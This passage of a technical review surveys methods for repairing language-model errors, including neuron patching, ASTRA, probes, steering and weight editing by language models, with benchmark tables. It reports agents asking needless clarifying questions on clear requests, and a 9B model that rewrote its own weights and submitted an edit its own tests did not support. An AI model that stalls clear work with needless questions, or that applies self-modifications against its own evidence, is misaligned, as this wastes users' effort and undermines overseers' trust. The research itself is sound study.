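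Imtiaz and colleagues compared IRepair with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains all the weights to prefer the harmless text in each pair. Across two GPT-2 models and GPT-Neo, with 0.8 to 1.6 billion parameters, the stronger version of IRepair reduced the toxicity score by an average of 88.7%, compared with 61.8% for DPO. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by an average of 11% with IRepair and 20.3% with DPO. The headline result is based on the ratios between these figures: IRepair reduced toxicity 43.6% more than DPO, with 46% less disruption to general performance. The perplexity advantage came from the GPT-2 models, as the two methods were nearly level on GPT-Neo.

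The choice of block made a large difference in these experiments. When the program trained the least sensitive block in each pass, toxicity stayed close to its original level. Choosing one block in advance worked well on only one of the three models, and only with the penalty on ordinary text.

Li and Wang (2025) reran both methods in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* and added a larger model, Pythia. The table shows their results for IRepair without the penalty.

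| Toxicity score (lower is better) | Before repair | DPO | IRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, 0.8B | 41.9 | 30.6 | 19.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.6B | 44.8 | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3B | 39.7 | 23.5 | 20.8 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 39.0 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

IRepair kept its advantage on the GPT-2 models, but DPO did better on Pythia, where adding the penalty made IRepair even worse, at 24.1. The results varied a lot between runs, by as much as 12 points either way for IRepair on GPT-Neo, and the toxicity test had only 50 prompts. A learned classifier scored toxicity in both papers, so some of the reduction could come from text whose toxicity the classifier underestimates.

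### Patching individual neurons

MINT, the method in *Neuron Patching*, corrects one wrong token at a time. It scores each feed-forward neuron by combining its activation with its gradient, and keeps the top ten. A patch moves a neuron's write vector along the difference between the two vectors that represent the right and wrong tokens in the model's final layer. MINT tries a patch on each of the ten neurons and measures how much it narrows the probability gap between the two tokens. It then applies the most effective patch first and continues until the right token is the most probable. If five neurons aren't enough, it restores the original weights.

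MINT tests trial patches because the neurons that contribute most to an error may not be the best at correcting it. It therefore never fully followed the debugging analogy, though it still considered only neurons with high attribution scores.

In one example, a code model had called a nonexistent function, `distance.manhattan()`, to compute the Manhattan distance. After the patch, it called the correct function, `cityblock()`, even when the request was about estimating a forklift's workload, and it still used `chebyshev()` for the Chebyshev distance. Correcting the original failure is a much weaker test than handling these other requests correctly. When MINT picked its candidate neurons at random, it still corrected the original failures consistently, but accuracy on related cases rose by less than one percentage point, compared with 27 to 68 points for the normal version.

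Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, turned MINT into a training method called STAR. It disables each layer in turn to see how much the loss changes, keeps the layers with the largest effect, and selects neurons within them by activation and gradient. It then calculates a weight change $W_\Delta$ that would shift the hidden state along the difference between the right and wrong tokens, and takes up to ten steps of the form

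$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,|W_\Delta|\odot\operatorname{sign}(G),$$

where $G$ is the gradient of the loss and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The gradient determines only whether each weight goes up or down, while $W_\Delta$ determines how far it moves.

On a set of shell commands, CodeLlama-7B originally got 55.7% of the tokens right. MINT raised this to 65.7%, and STAR raised it to 92.1% in less than half the time. But STAR did no better than ordinary gradient descent on OpenCoder-8B when each method corrected several failures together. All these scores come from the failures that the methods had just repaired.

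Scores on other cases were much less consistent. On a scale where 1 is best, STAR scored 0.93 on CodeLlama-7B for its effect on related cases, but only 0.11 for leaving unrelated ones alone. MINT had the opposite problem, scoring 0.01 and 0.99. On OpenCoder-8B, STAR scored 0.38 and 0.89, so the same method can change too many cases in one model and too few in another.

Even within a single answer, one correction can cause another error. StarCoder2-7B wrote "script" in a file name that should have contained "job". Both MINT and STAR corrected the file name, but the repaired models also wrote "job" earlier in the command, where it didn't belong. Correcting tokens separately doesn't account for neurons that affect several of them.

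### How ASTRA builds a patch

Gu, Zhang and colleagues correct all the failing tokens together in *Mind the Gaps* (October 2026). Their method, ASTRA, repairs code models that have learned an outdated version of a library. In their main example, a new release has removed the parameter `loop` from the function `wait_for`, but the model still passes `loop`, so its code fails.

ASTRA receives a description of the new interface, a programming task and a reference solution. It presents the description and task in four formats, including a Markdown document and a one-sentence instruction, so that the patch depends less on any one wording.

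The program runs the model on each version followed by the reference solution, and records the logits before every token of the solution. The preceding text is always correct, so one mistake can't cause others. At the end of the call to `wait_for`, the correct token is a closing parenthesis, but the model gives a higher logit to a comma, which would introduce another argument.

A token's lead is its logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. ASTRA treats a token as failing if its lead is below 5, even if the model already predicts it correctly. A lead of 5 makes the right token about 150 times as probable as the next most probable token, which leaves some margin in case a user words the request differently. The shortfall $\gamma_t$ is 5 minus the lead. For example, if the comma's logit is 1 higher than the parenthesis's, the parenthesis has a lead of −1 and a shortfall of 6.

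ASTRA then calculates how each neuron affects the lead. Before producing logits, the model divides the final hidden state by its overall size $s_t$ and multiplies each entry by a fixed gain, $g$. If $W_y$ is the output layer's vector for token $y$, the contrast between the right token $y_t$ and its rival $p_t$ is

$$c_t=(W_{y_t}-W_{p_t})\odot g.$$

Adding a small vector $v$ to the final hidden state changes the lead by about $c_t\cdot v/s_t$. Neuron $j$ adds $k_{j,t}w_j$, so its score is

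$$\text{score}_j=\sum_t\left|\frac{k_{j,t}\,(c_t\cdot w_j)}{s_t}\right|,$$

summed over the failing tokens. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at the parenthesis and $c_t\cdot w_j/s_t$ is −0.3. It lowers the parenthesis's lead by 0.6 and adds 0.6 to the score. The formula uses absolute values because a patch can redirect a neuron whether it currently favours the parenthesis or the comma.

The program keeps the quarter of the layers with the highest total scores, and selects about 16 neurons in them for every token of the solution. On average this came to less than 1% of the model's feed-forward neurons. The patch must change their write vectors by amounts $\delta w_j$ that remove every shortfall:

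$$\sum_j\frac{k_{j,t}\,(c_t\cdot\delta w_j)}{s_t}=\gamma_t\quad\text{for every failing token }t.$$

There are far more weights than failing tokens, so many patches satisfy these equations. ASTRA chooses the one with the smallest weighted change, which has the form

$$\delta w_j=D_j\sum_u\lambda_u\,k_{j,u}\,d_u.$$

Here $d_u$ is the direction that raises the lead of token $u$ while disturbing the logits as a whole as little as possible, and $\lambda_u$ is the strength of that token's correction. The factor $D_j$ is smaller for neurons that are active on unrelated prompts, a simplified version of the null-space projection with which the editing method AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge. Putting this form into the equations leaves only the strengths to find:

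$$A\lambda=\gamma,\qquad A_{tu}=\frac{c_t\cdot d_u}{s_t}\sum_j D_j\,k_{j,t}\,k_{j,u}.$$

The entry $A_{tu}$ tells how much a correction for token $u$ changes the lead of token $t$. Suppose the parenthesis has a shortfall of 6, a later token has a shortfall of 3, and every unit of correction for one lowers the other's lead by 0.5. Correcting the parenthesis alone takes 6 units, which increases the later token's shortfall to 6. Correcting that token then leaves the parenthesis 3 short again. The joint system is

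$$\lambda_1-0.5\lambda_2=6,\qquad -0.5\lambda_1+\lambda_2=3,$$

and its solution, $\lambda_1=10$ and $\lambda_2=8$, removes both shortfalls at once.

The equations are only approximate because later layers react to the changed hidden state, its size changes, and another token may replace the comma as the closest rival. The program therefore writes the patch into the weights, runs the model on all four versions again, and solves a new system for the tokens that still fail. It keeps the same neurons and stops when no token fails or after ten rounds. It doesn't run the solution's tests during this loop, so they remain a separate check on the finished patch.

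### ASTRA's results

Gu and colleagues tested ASTRA on 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks. For each task, they repaired a fresh copy of the model, then gave that copy the task in its original wording without the interface description. The score, Pass@1, is the percentage of tasks where the model's single answer passed all the tests.

| Pass@1 (%) | Unrepaired | AlphaEdit | LoRA | STAR | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
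| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 7.4 | 17.0 | 7.7 | 25.1 | 40.2 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 6.2 | 26.4 | 11.6 | 45.2 | 77.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 17.4 | 31.2 | 23.5 | 39.7 | 61.9 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 37.1 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 64.0 | 90.8 |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 20.3 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 44.1 | 47.3 |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 32.5 | 62.9 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 82.8 |
| Average | 20.1 | 38.7 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 66.7 |

ASTRA had the highest score in every row, though its lead over STAR and LoRA on OxCoder's Python tasks could be due to chance. An ASTRA repair took 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 5.8 for STAR and 1.3 for LoRA. ASTRA improved scores mainly by reducing the kinds of failures that an outdated interface would cause. For instance, the compiler rejected 44.8% of the models' Rust answers before repair and 11.6% after.

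Correcting the tokens one after another, instead of solving for all of them together, lowered ASTRA's Pass@1 by 34.2 percentage points. Tasks averaged between 85 and 293 failing tokens, depending on the model and language and counting each format separately, so corrections had many chances to interfere with one another. Lowering the required lead from 5 to 1 reduced Pass@1 by 31.4 points. Using only one of the four formats reduced it by 6.5 points, which still left ASTRA well ahead of STAR.

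The LoRA baseline was fairly weak. It was trained for ten steps on one version of the prompt, with default settings, while Gu and colleagues had tuned ASTRA on an eighth of the tasks. Leaving those tasks out barely changed ASTRA's average, but longer or better-tuned LoRA training might have narrowed the gap.

A more serious limitation is that the reference solution used in the repair also solves the test task. A patched model could pass by reproducing that solution, without being able to call `wait_for` correctly in any other program. ASTRA also did well with a third style of prompt that differed from both the repair prompts and the original wording, so it had not simply memorised the wording, but it could still have memorised the solution. The methods can be compared fairly because they all learned from the same solutions, but 66.7% is not an estimate of how often a patched model would use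 the new interface correctly in new code.

To measure side effects, Gu and colleagues repaired models on each of 132 short Python problems and checked them on 32 others. They compared the models' predictions with the reference code using BLEU, a score based on matching short sequences of tokens.

| Change in BLEU on other problems (%) | MiniCPM5-1B | OpenCoder-8B | OxCoder-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | −10.77 | −1.42 | −4.83 |
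| LoRA | −0.15 | +0.09 | −2.37 |
| STAR | −1.66 | +0.16 | −1.59 |
| ASTRA | −4.11 | −0.14 | −2.03 |

ASTRA's side effects were small on the two larger models and about the same as those of STAR and LoRA. They were clearly larger on the small model, probably because the number of neurons ASTRA changes depends mainly on the solution's length. In the library repairs, ASTRA changed 0.76% to 0.95% of the neurons in the small model, but only 0.22% to 0.52% in the larger ones. Gu and colleagues had also chosen the settings using the larger models.

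BLEU is a rough measure of damage, because one wrong token can break a program while barely affecting the score. The models also predicted each token from the correct preceding code, so errors couldn't build up. Because every repair started from the original weights, the experiments don't show the effect of installing many patches in the same model.

### The neurons behind an error and the neurons that can fix it

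Gu and colleagues also tested the assumption that the parts most responsible for an error are the best ones to change. For each task, they calculated a patch that could change every neuron in the selected layers, then identified the neurons that contributed most to it, which they call natural carriers. They compared these with the same number of top-ranked neurons by ASTRA's attribution score.

The overlap between the two lists (the neurons they share divided by all the neurons on either list) averaged between 0.15 and 0.20. At that level, two lists of 100 neurons would have only about 26 to 33 in common. Unrelated lists would have an overlap of about 0.02, so attribution provides some information. But the overlap did not exceed 0.29 in any of the 1,332 repairs.

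The formulas explain most of the mismatch. The attribution score depends on both a neuron's activation and the current direction of its write vector. A neuron's share of the unrestricted patch depends on its activation and on how active it is on unrelated prompts, but not on the current direction, because the patch adds a new one. A strongly active neuron that currently has no effect on the choice between the comma and the parenthesis therefore gets a low attribution score but could be an excellent place for the correction.

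Attribution may still be useful for choosing neurons. ASTRA patches the neurons with the highest attribution scores, and its repairs usually work because many different sets of neurons can satisfy the same equations. The natural carriers are also not an independent standard, since ASTRA's own formula selects them. Gu and colleagues did not test whether patching the same number of natural carriers would work better.

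They also found that different neurons need very different patches. For the 32 most useful neurons in a layer, the average cosine similarity between patches was within 0.009 of zero, so the patches were nearly perpendicular on average. Each neuron's patch combines corrections for the tokens on which that neuron is active, and these combinations differ between neurons. Methods that move all the neurons in the same direction therefore have a problem, because no single direction could serve them all.

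The average similarity alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because positive and negative similarities would also nearly cancel if all the patches lay along one line but half of them pointed the opposite way. The average absolute similarity would be a better measure. The large loss from correcting tokens one after another is stronger evidence that a patch must fit the whole failure, though it doesn't test whether each neuron needs its own direction.

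### Repair without a backward pass

ASTRA chooses the neurons and calculates the patch without a backward pass. It does use a derivative, $c_t/s_t$, which is the rate at which the lead changes with the final hidden state when the overall size is held fixed. The output layer is simple enough that ASTRA can compute this derivative directly from a formula. Backpropagation would also capture how a patch affects the layers above it. ASTRA leaves those effects out of its equations and corrects for them by running the model again after each round. This probably works because ASTRA patches only late layers, with no patches in the first 58% of the model's depth.

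Gu and colleagues tested whether they could choose better neurons by using gradients. They kept ASTRA's patch formula but replaced its score with one of two that require a backward pass, based on the gradient of either the loss or the lead. They ran these tests on a third of the tasks.

| Pass@1 (%) | Gradient of the loss | Gradient of the lead | ASTRA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 29.8 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
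| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 64.0 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 25.0 | 27.9 | 61.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 78.8 | 78.0 | 89.0 |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 40.4 | 42.3 | 46.2 |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 82.6 | 85.6 | 80.5 |

Selecting neurons by gradient gave no reliable benefit, and it did much worse on OpenCoder-8B. The neurons selected this way also needed larger changes, which can make ASTRA's approximate equations less accurate. However, the comparison favours ASTRA's score because it measures the same direct effect that the patch formula uses. A gradient-based score might do better with an update that also accounts for later layers.

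Lasting repairs with a known correct answer therefore don't require backpropagation, and using a gradient method is justified only by better results or fewer side effects. LoRA, which uses backpropagation, was twice as fast as ASTRA and did less damage to the small model, so speed is not a reason to avoid gradients here.

When nobody has a correct answer and sampling never produces one, ASTRA has nothing to learn from, but SDPO can still learn from error messages and TTT-Discover from graded rewards.

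Another option is to try changes to the weights and keep those that improve the test results. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters repaired a deliberately damaged copy of itself this way. It first edited the copy's earliest layers, but this did not improve the test results. It then measured the weight matrices, found one in layer 30 that stood out, and limited the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. The copy could then solve problems it had failed before.

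Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, tested how much such a repair depends on the language model directing it. They damaged five small models by adding the same direction to 64 write vectors in each of two layers. A language model then chose from a menu of edits that estimate the added direction and remove it, with up to five trials on 32 questions. On Pythia-70M this restored accuracy to 65.6%, but a fixed rule with no language model reached 66.2%. An automatic search scored 0% on Pythia-70M and matched the language model on two of the other damaged models.

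Removing a direction can restore a model's behaviour without restoring its weights. If a write vector was originally (1, 2) and the damage added (3, 0), removing the component along the damaged direction leaves (0, 2) rather than (1, 2). Bolla and colleagues had also put the fault in a few places, in a form their edits could remove. An ordinary mistake, such as the faulty median function, may not have a cause confined to a few places. When Bolla and colleagues applied the same kind of edit to undamaged models, accuracy on a separate set of questions rose or fell only slightly.

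## Whether locating the error inside the model helps

A targeted repair requires finding the part of the model responsible for an error and changing that part so that the error goes away. A method can find the right part without correcting the error.

### Finding an error without fixing it

Sudoku is a good test because every cell has exactly one correct digit. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 4×4 puzzles to study a masked diffusion model, which starts from a blank answer and fills in the tokens over many steps. Normally the model never changes a token once it has filled it in. Oh and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to tell wrong cells from correct ones. Given one wrong cell and one correct cell, the probe rated the wrong one as more likely to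 be wrong 83.8% of the time (an AUROC of 0.838), compared with 68.5% for the model's own confidence.

Oh and colleagues then blanked a single wrong cell, left everything else in place and had the model fill it in again. On average, the model gave the same wrong digit a probability of 0.87. Using the answer key to blank every wrong cell at once repaired only 6 of 77 failed puzzles. Blanking some of the reasoning written after the first error as well raised this to 13. The rest of the text was consistent with the mistake and led the model back to it. Something similar could happen with the median function if a comment above the return line describes the function as returning the middle element.

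Rewriting a larger region worked better. DiVR, the method that Oh and colleagues built on this finding, scores the unfinished answer after every block of 32 tokens. If the score is low, it generates four alternatives for the whole block and keeps the best. Average accuracy on five maths and coding test sets rose from 35.3% to 43.4%. Generating four complete answers and choosing one with the same verifier reached 44.9%, so locating the bad block saved compute but didn't improve accuracy over choosing among complete answers.

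In ordinary reasoning, even finding the error is difficult. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong solutions to hard maths problems by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. At various points in each solution, they had the model write up to 16 new continuations and measured how many reached the right answer. If $V_t$ is this success rate after step $t$, the best rate still to come is

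$$V_t^*=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'}.$$

The failing step is the first at which $V_t^*$ drops to 0.1 or below. In more than half of the wrong solutions, the value was already below 0.1 before the first step, so no single step caused the failure. In others, it stayed above 0.1 to the end, so another attempt could have succeeded.

For solutions that had a failing step, no individual probe located it more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step based only on the solution's length. With the 4B model, a probe trained specifically for this task did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes did, but only with one of two training settings. The task is difficult partly because the definition of a failing step depends on what the model writes later, while the probe reads only the solution so far.

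A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had a related problem. With the 8B model, it rated 81% of the solutions ruined by a single step as at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of those where another attempt could have worked. It would therefore miss most of the failures best suited to targeted repair. A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, reversed this ordering, so the pattern depends on how the probe is trained as well as on what the hidden states contain.

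Even an accurate probe may not supply a useful correction. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with only 3 million parameters on a version of Countdown where it writes out each operation and can go back to an earlier state. By the end of a solution, a linear probe could predict whether the answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues tried three ways of turning such information into a vector to add to the model's activations:

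- using the probe's own weights
- subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones
- using gradient descent to find a vector that makes a correct final answer more probable.

None of the vectors helped consistently. In one of the best results, the vector found by gradient descent corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. Adding vectors at more points in the solution mainly made more correct answers wrong. The vectors did change the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked, so they weren't simply too weak to have an effect.

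A likely reason is that a fixed vector applies the same change on every problem, even though one problem may need a multiplication next and another a subtraction. The result is therefore evidence against reusing one vector for all problems, as Amortized Latent Steering does, but not against methods such as GradCuit that calculate a new gradient for each problem.

### Suppressing a wrong operation

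Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2025) corrected some errors after locating them. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, they replaced each feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, a network that imitates the block using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as multiplication. For every reasoning step, a program builds a graph of which features influenced the output and by how much. A classifier then predicts from the graph's structure whether the step is correct. Zhao and colleagues call the method circuit-based reasoning verification.

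It detected errors better than the alternatives tested. On multi-step arithmetic, its AUROC was 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best alternative, and on GSM8K it was 0.702, compared with 0.626. But a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the errors also flagged 37% of the correct arithmetic steps and 80% of the correct GSM8K steps. A classifier trained on arithmetic did not transfer to GSM8K, where its AUROC was only 0.570.

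In one example, the model had to evaluate $7\times((5+9)+7)$. It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the other 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the error to an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they reran the step with that feature set to zero, the model wrote $14+7=21$ and went on to the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

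These examples are evidence that individual features can cause errors, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how often such repairs succeed. A person also had to interpret the feature and know that addition should come first. The correction is right only for that step, because the next line of the solution needs multiplication, so permanently suppressing the feature would probably cause new errors.

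### Testing every choice of layers

Even if repairing a chosen part of a model works, repairing other parts might have worked as well. In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) checked all the alternatives for a small image classifier with seven groups of layers. Pasichnyk measured the gradient in each group on the 453 test images that the network got wrong, then retrained the three groups with the largest gradients, which reduced the number of errors by 7. An earlier version of the paper had taken a similar improvement as evidence that the gradient identifies the right layers to repair.

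There are only 35 ways to choose three groups out of seven, so Pasichnyk retrained every combination. The one selected by the gradient came 11th, and a random choice would do at least as well 31% of the time. It did no better even though Pasichnyk used the same test images for ranking and scoring, which should have favoured it. The best combination removed 18 errors and included a group that the gradient had ranked sixth.

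The ranking was still somewhat useful. Combinations that included the top-ranked group removed 6.2 errors on average, while the others added 1.4. The three worst combinations, which added between 13 and 20 errors, contained only groups ranked in the bottom four. In this network, the gradient was therefore more useful for identifying layers to avoid than for finding the best ones. But accuracy differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the best and worst combinations, and language models may behave differently.

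This also affects how to interpret IRepair, which did much better when it trained the most sensitive block than the least sensitive one. A ranking that could only identify blocks to avoid would produce the same contrast, so comparing the selected block with randomly chosen ones would be more informative.

### Agents that ask needless questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) compared targeted and untargeted weight changes in five language models. An agent receives a short request, such as shipping the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items. It must either act on one item or ask a question. Each request appears twice with the same wording, once with a list that makes its meaning clear and once with a list that leaves it ambiguous. The error to repair is asking a question when the request is clear.

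Zavattari and colleagues considered 13 model families and kept the five that, when given clear requests, sometimes asked a question and sometimes acted. Four of the five asked needlessly 84–90% of the time, while Phi-4 did so 36% of the time. A program that knew the right item stood in for a human supervisor and either marked each reply as acceptable or supplied a correction. Two people judged samples of the replies and nearly always agreed with the program.

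For every layer, they trained a probe to predict from the hidden state at the end of the prompt whether the model would ask or act. The probe's weights give a direction $d$ of length 1, and the correction sets the hidden state's position along this direction to a chosen value $c$:

$$h'=h+(c-d\cdot h)\,d.$$

Suppose the position averages 4 when the model asks a question and 1 when it acts. A mild push moves it to 1, and a strong push moves it twice as far, to −2. Zavattari and colleagues chose the layer using training examples, then tested it on new ones. The strong push turned 72–100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the model. The mild push did this for 12–20% of them on four models and 75% on Phi-4. The selected layers were between 55% and 81% of the way up the models, so a location found in one model can't simply be reused in another.

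Pushing in random directions never removed more than 1 of 74 questions. But these tests used only the mild push, and the average positions for asking and acting are almost the same along a random direction, so the hidden state barely moved. As with GradCuit's random control, we don't know what an equally large random push would do.

Another probe could detect from the hidden state whether the request was ambiguous. In every model except Phi-4, it classified clear requests as clear even when the model asked about them. Moving the hidden state further in the "clear" direction removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. Since changing the information about ambiguity had almost no effect on whether the models asked, training them to recognise ambiguity better would probably not solve the problem.

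On Qwen, Zavattari and colleagues also tried applying the push only when one probe indicated a clear request and the other indicated that the model was about to ask. In three runs of 200 requests, total errors fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Adding an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions made the results worse in every run. On Gemma, the direction learned from the supervisor's labels was the most direct reading of the error, but again not the best way to correct it. A direction learned by contrasting instructions to always ask and never ask worked better.

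They then tried to make the correction permanent with two LoRA updates. One changed only a band of layers around the effective one, and the other changed all layers, as in ordinary imitation training. Both learned from the same data, which combined the supervisor's corrections with replies that the model had already got right. A run passed if it met four conditions:

- The supervisor intervened no more than half as often.
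- The total cost of supervision, including time spent watching the agent, fell by at least half.
- The model asked at most ten fewer justified questions out of about 100.
- Its score on a general ability test fell by no more than five points.

| Runs that passed | Selected layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
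| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On Qwen, both versions greatly reduced the effort of supervision, but the all-layer version lost 11 to 14 justified questions in each run. It also made the model repeat questions the user had already answered. On the next three models, the targeted version was the one that lost too many justified questions: 12 to 15 on OLMo 3, 51 to 92 on Mistral Nemo, and all of them on Gemma. The result on Phi-4 was less clear. The targeted version reduced total errors by at least 61% in every run, but Phi-4 made few errors to begin with, so most of the supervision effort went into watching it, and that effort falls slowly.

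Restricting the layers also reduces the number of trainable weights (from 15 million to 3.3 million on Qwen), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. The number of layers clearly mattered on Gemma. With three layers trained, the model couldn't learn the corrections. With 8 to 12, it learned them by never asking anything. It learned to ask when appropriate only with 18 of the 26 layers trained. Training the same number of layers elsewhere in the model would better test whether location matters.

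There is also no reliable way to predict which version will work. After the first two models, Zavattari and colleagues proposed a rule based on the similarity between the direction for asking needless questions and the direction for asking questions in general. The similarity was low on Qwen and high on Gemma. OLMo 3 had the lowest similarity, so the rule predicted that the targeted version would pass, but that version failed. They then added a second rule based on the depth of the effective layer. The two rules made opposite predictions for Phi-4, and its first run contradicted both. They had committed to limits on further rule-making and didn't propose a third rule.

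Sometimes the cause is in the prompt rather than the weights. Zavattari and colleagues had planned to study agents that repeated a question after the user had answered it, which happened in 45–67% of cases. The prompts turned out to omit the question the agent had just asked. Adding it eliminated the repetition in both models tested.

### Stopping a reasoning loop

Qwen3.5-0.8B has a fault that affects nearly all its answers. When it reasons before answering, it usually repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, access to the smaller model's weights. Astra changed 131,072 of those weights, or 0.015%, without using gradients. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer.

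In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) tested whether ordinary gradient descent could do the same. To create the training data, Syed had the model answer competition problems with its reasoning mode switched off, kept the answers that matched the known solutions, and rewrote them in the reasoning format with a marker to end the reasoning. A program then totaled each weight's gradients across these examples and made only the weights with the largest totals trainable. Training took between two and nine minutes on one GPU.

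With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model scored 15.4% on MATH-500. Syed compared weights selected by gradient with randomly selected ones, which were trained in the same way:

| Number of weights | Chosen by gradient (%) | Chosen at random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0 | not tested |
| 1,398 | 42.9 | 16.3 |
| 139,750 | 45.5 | 43.4 |

The choice of which weights to edit made a large difference when 1,398 were changed but very little when 139,750 were changed, which is about the size of Astra's edit. Changing only a small number of weights therefore does not show that an editor has found the cause of a fault. The results in the table used 7,111 training examples, but using 50 was almost as good, giving 39.6% with 1,398 weights.

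The location of the smaller edits has a simple explanation. In the 1,398-weight edit, 64% of the weights belong to four columns in the first three layers. Each column multiplies one number in the model's internal computation, and these four numbers hardly change from one token to the next. If such a number is always close to $\mu$, changing its column by $\Delta$ adds almost the same vector to every hidden state:

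$$(w+\Delta)\mu-w\mu=\mu\Delta.$$

A bias term $b$ would normally do this, but Qwen3.5's layers don't have any. Syed trained an edit confined to these four columns, calculated the constant vectors it produced, and added them to the original model without changing any weights. On 96 problems, the model with the added vectors scored 45.8%, compared with 42.7% for the edited model and 11.5% for the original.

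Gradient selection had found where an edit could efficiently push the model towards finishing, but the loops may begin elsewhere. ASTRA's attribution scores showed a similar difference between the neurons behind an error and those best able to correct it. In Syed's edit, the 36% of the weights outside the four columns scored about 33% on their own, compared with about 25% for the weights inside them.

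The edit adds little mathematical skill. With reasoning off, the original model already scored 41.0%, close to what most of the edited models scored with reasoning on. The largest edit did somewhat better, scoring 48.0% with an 8,192-token limit. A LoRA update that changed 409 million weights also scored 41.0%, about the same as the much smaller edits. The improvement carried over to GSM8K, but again only to about the original model's score with reasoning off, and it did not carry over to coding problems.

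Astra's edit works quite differently. It changes the contribution of 64 neurons in each of layers 15 and 19 along a single direction $u$:

$$W'=W-6\,uu^{\top}W.$$

This multiplies the part of their output along $u$ by −5. The effect depends on the input and is stronger when the model is looping. The two edits point in nearly perpendicular directions, so there are at least two quite different ways to reduce the same fault.

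Which edit is better depends on the token limit. Using Astra's test settings, Syed found that Astra's edit scored 6.7% with 4,096 tokens, while the 1,398-weight gradient edit scored 39.5%. With 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and the gradient edit 45.7%. At the higher limit, the model finished fewer of its answers with Astra's edit than with the gradient edit (67.8% against 87.6%), but a larger share of the finished answers were right (76.8% against 52.2%).

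Combining the two edits gave the best result. Syed added the 139,750-weight gradient edit at half strength to Astra's edit, and the model scored 62.2% while using about half as many tokens as with Astra's edit alone. Syed chose this strength from three options using the test problems, so the score may be slightly too high, but the combination still scored 59.8% at quarter strength. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning while the gradient edit helps the model stop when it has finished.

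### Edits without gradients

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Qwen3.5 models of several sizes tried to improve themselves without gradients. The 27B model's best edit raised its accuracy on new problems by 6.6 percentage points, from 57.2% to 63.8%. It added the same amount to a timing parameter in every layer that uses linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. An earlier, more targeted edit weakened a direction in layer 8 associated with unfinished answers but gained only 1.1 points. The later procedure let the model test several edits side by side, which may account for some of the difference.

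The 9B model did much worse. It altered its weights with random noise and submitted an edit that its own tests did not support. Its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to 0%. The 27B model also proposed harmful edits, but tested and dropped them. Under the procedure that produced the 6.6-point gain, it submitted an edit in only three of the first eight sessions. Testing the edits therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as knowing where to make them.

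Locating the error helped greatly in the deliberately damaged copy of the 27B model. The full repair raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, but keeping only the change to the abnormal matrix in layer 30 raised it to 55.0%, close to the undamaged model's 58.5%. The changes to the other 19 matrices had made the repair worse. This case was unusually favourable because the researchers had put all the damage in that one matrix.

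After deciding where to edit, an agent has to calculate the new weights. In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) calculates them with formulas that require only forward passes. On 15 editing tasks, Kimi K3.1 scored 10.3 when it wrote its own editing code, 29.9 with standard linear-algebra tools and 65.7 with Yao's formulas. Yao's method scored 81.1 with no language model making the decisions, compared with 75.7 for GPT-6.1 Sol, the best published agent. These tasks suit the method because it can detect the problem from the weights or from the model's activations on examples. Yao still sees a role for language models in planning more open-ended edits.

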